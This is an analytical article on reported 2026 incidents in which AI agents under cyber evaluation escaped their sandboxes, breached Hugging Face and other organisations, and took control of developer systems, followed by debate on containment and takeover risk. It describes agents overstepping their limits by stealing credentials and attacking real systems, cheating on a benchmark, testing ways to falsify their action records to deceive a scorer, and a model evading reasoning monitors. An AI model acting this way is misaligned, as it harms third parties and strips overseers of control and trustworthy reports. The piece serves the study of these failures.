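On 8 July, agents began reaching the internet through a flaw in the shared service. Two days later, one of them found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them for the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined in. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They went from a foothold on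 one worker to administrative access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours.

OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, Hugging Face had told the police but still didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

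The company had seen parts of the problem long before then, as this timeline from its own report shows.

| Date in 2026 | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop. |
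| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents get out through a separate flaw that nobody knew about. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to another investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack, informs the company and stops the tests. |
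| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Between 5 and 8 July, staff found a serious breach, repaired the holes they knew about and restarted the tests, but agents got out again a day later. Those in charge of incident response had not yet realized that agents were communicating with one another.

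Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July, some had administrator control of a cluster of its computers. On the same day, agents based on a different research model regained control of the shared service using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. One breakout can therefore make the next one easier, even for a different system. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the original research model on 25 July. Four days later, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found only after reporting that the others were shut down.

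### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, saying the agents looked for solutions to their tasks on other people's computers. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly different account. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to get the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

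OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could apparently have submitted their cheated answers and passed, so they broke into another company because of a false belief about how OpenAI would judge them. This case qualifies the worry about information leaking in, because what the agents learned about their keepers' methods from a published paper made them more dangerous even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

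The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would help the group and because they tended to help their peers. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the task, and several crashed or ended their own runs doing so. Others looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small tests of such methods. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer and didn't mention deceiving people.

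OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training, where agents had sometimes earned a reward after finding an unintended way round a broken or impossible task. This reinforced the habit of probing their surroundings. In one of the research model's training runs, such probing became more common over time.

The account of motives deserves some caution. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. They had far too much material to read on their own, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out, and they worried that it had described the agents too charitably. The number of messages is probably more reliable than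 the explanation of why the agents wrote them.

### Tests that left a route open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and got into a real organisation's systems. The models had internet access because someone had set up the tests wrongly, not because they had found a hidden flaw in their confinement. Their instructions had described a simulation.

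The three cases accounted for six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed (Willison, 2026), or about one in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real target if it could, because many of the other runs may have offered no way to reach one.

The models differed in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 continued and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour before it disappeared. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed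 to abort, then read a user's personal information on someone else's system.

AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a blog post that relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes an experiment with Google's Gemini. It says that on 20 October the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, whose name was on the problem set. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. This case is weaker evidence than the others because only Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, and Epoch couldn't confirm which model was involved.

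More cases came to light in the autumn, most of them from OpenAI's own reviews:

- In September OpenAI reported six incidents under a new disclosure policy, which Forlini (2026) covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.
- On 16 October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover them.
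- In early November Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported that an internal research model had bypassed limits on its sandbox while trying to reach the internet.
- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.
- On 23 November the Australian government released documents about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June while researching medical spending, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts.

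The email scripts were not a breakout, since nothing left the agent's environment. Computer failures should not all be counted as breakouts either. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found that investigations into November outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and several other organisations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a software bug and the installation of a router. When the outages hit, the Homeland Security secretary had passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence was responsible.

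Total counts are also hard to interpret. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reports of AI systems acting outside human control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the rise may come from publicity about Hugging Face, which gave people a reason to look for and report such incidents.

### Weak systems and weak boxes

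The breakouts count against the claim that a weak system needs no box. All the models involved fall well short of superintelligence, yet once outside, some of them stole data, deleted records or took control of other people's computers. The organisations affected would have been better off if the boxes had held, even though this is the kind of harm that criminal hackers do and is far less serious than the disasters Yudkowsky describes. The UK institute's test, which deliberately gave agents internet access, is also evidence against the claim.

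These cases give much less support to the claim that no box can hold a superintelligence. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service with flaws that agents could exploit, and Anthropic's tests had an open connection. None of the cases involved a machine in a locked room with no network. After 20 July OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment and initially blocked all outgoing network access there. It could evidently have done so earlier, though this would have hindered its research somewhat.

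A critic of boxing can fairly answer that the boxes people build matter more than the ones they could build. OpenAI is a rich company with skilled engineers, and it knew it was testing models for hacking ability, yet it still used an environment that those models could leave. It accepted the extra risk because connections were useful. The breakouts are therefore better evidence that developers won't confine their systems properly than that they can't. The difference matters because a law or a change of priorities could fix the first problem but not the second.

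Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe agents that sought freedom for its own sake, the motive that many of the old arguments start from. The agents were pursuing a good score, and internet access was a means to it. This supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, since a narrow goal led to some of the same steps as a desire to escape would have. It gives less support to the further prediction that systems will protect their own existence, because some agents were willing to crash their own runs for the sake of the group.

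Narrow goals may have limited the damage too, since an agent that only wants to pass a test has little reason to take over a power station. But a goal can grow when many agents share it. On the message board, agents that began by seeking help with their own tasks ended up working on a general method of cheating for everyone. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

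Confinement that relies on people watching for trouble works only if they notice it in time. People found and stopped the breakouts we know about, but it often took them a long time. OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after its agents reached the internet in July. The Medicare intrusion happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days later. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April and came to light in July, and two of the three organisations had not detected anything.

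Some of the discoveries also depended on the agents being clumsy. OpenAI found the breach on 5 July because the agents overloaded the shared service until it stopped working. A more careful system might not have caused an outage. OpenAI now plans to rely more on AI that monitors the models' written reasoning. Such monitoring would probably have caught the July agents, which discussed their plans openly. But Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades it better than its predecessor in some tests, so the method may become less reliable as models improve.

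### Whether to blame the models or the walls

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the incidents as the beginning of a loss of control. At a conference in November he asked how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He said that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and then come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI confirmed in its report that agents took control of some of its systems, but it described those attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Russell's larger point still holds, because the company did lose control of machines it owned.

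Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, goes further. In his Hinton Lectures, also in November, he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years and that people are in an escalating conflict with the AI systems they build. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published version, summarises him as arguing that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The two main differences, in Wiblin's summary, were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

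Those are large differences. Because the copies had no ambition to take over, what they did in July resembles a real takeover attempt mainly in its methods and coordination. It does show that copies of a present-day model can organise themselves, share stolen access and keep going for days, which earlier writers on boxing could only assume of a future system. Whether the missing motives will appear depends on training, and the July events give no direct evidence about that.

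Others have also warned about what better agents might do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". She was speaking for herself, not for METR.

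People who work in computer security tend to put more of the blame on the systems around the model. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues against seeing the OpenAI case solely as a failure of AI. Firewalls that accidentally leave a connection open are an old problem, and instructions to a model can't make up for them. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure and finds that in three of them the weak point was the kind of infrastructure that school districts' technology offices already manage.

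This reading fits Anthropic's cases well, because a correct setup would have prevented them. It fits OpenAI's less well, because the agents used previously unknown flaws that nobody could have patched in advance. The Forescout author's answer is to assume that a capable agent will discover every path it can reach, and to make sure that none of them leads anywhere sensitive. Writers who call boxing futile start from nearly the same assumption but conclude that some path will always remain, while a security specialist thinks the builders can reduce the number of paths.

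Infrastructure also doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did. Two Claude models found real organisations through an open connection, and only one of them stopped when it realised they were real. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored. Better containment would have stopped all of these models, but a developer who can't be sure the containment will hold has good reason to care how the model inside tends to behave.

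OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. It later tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 without any change to their confinement. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and in July it took only one agent to find the login details that the others used.
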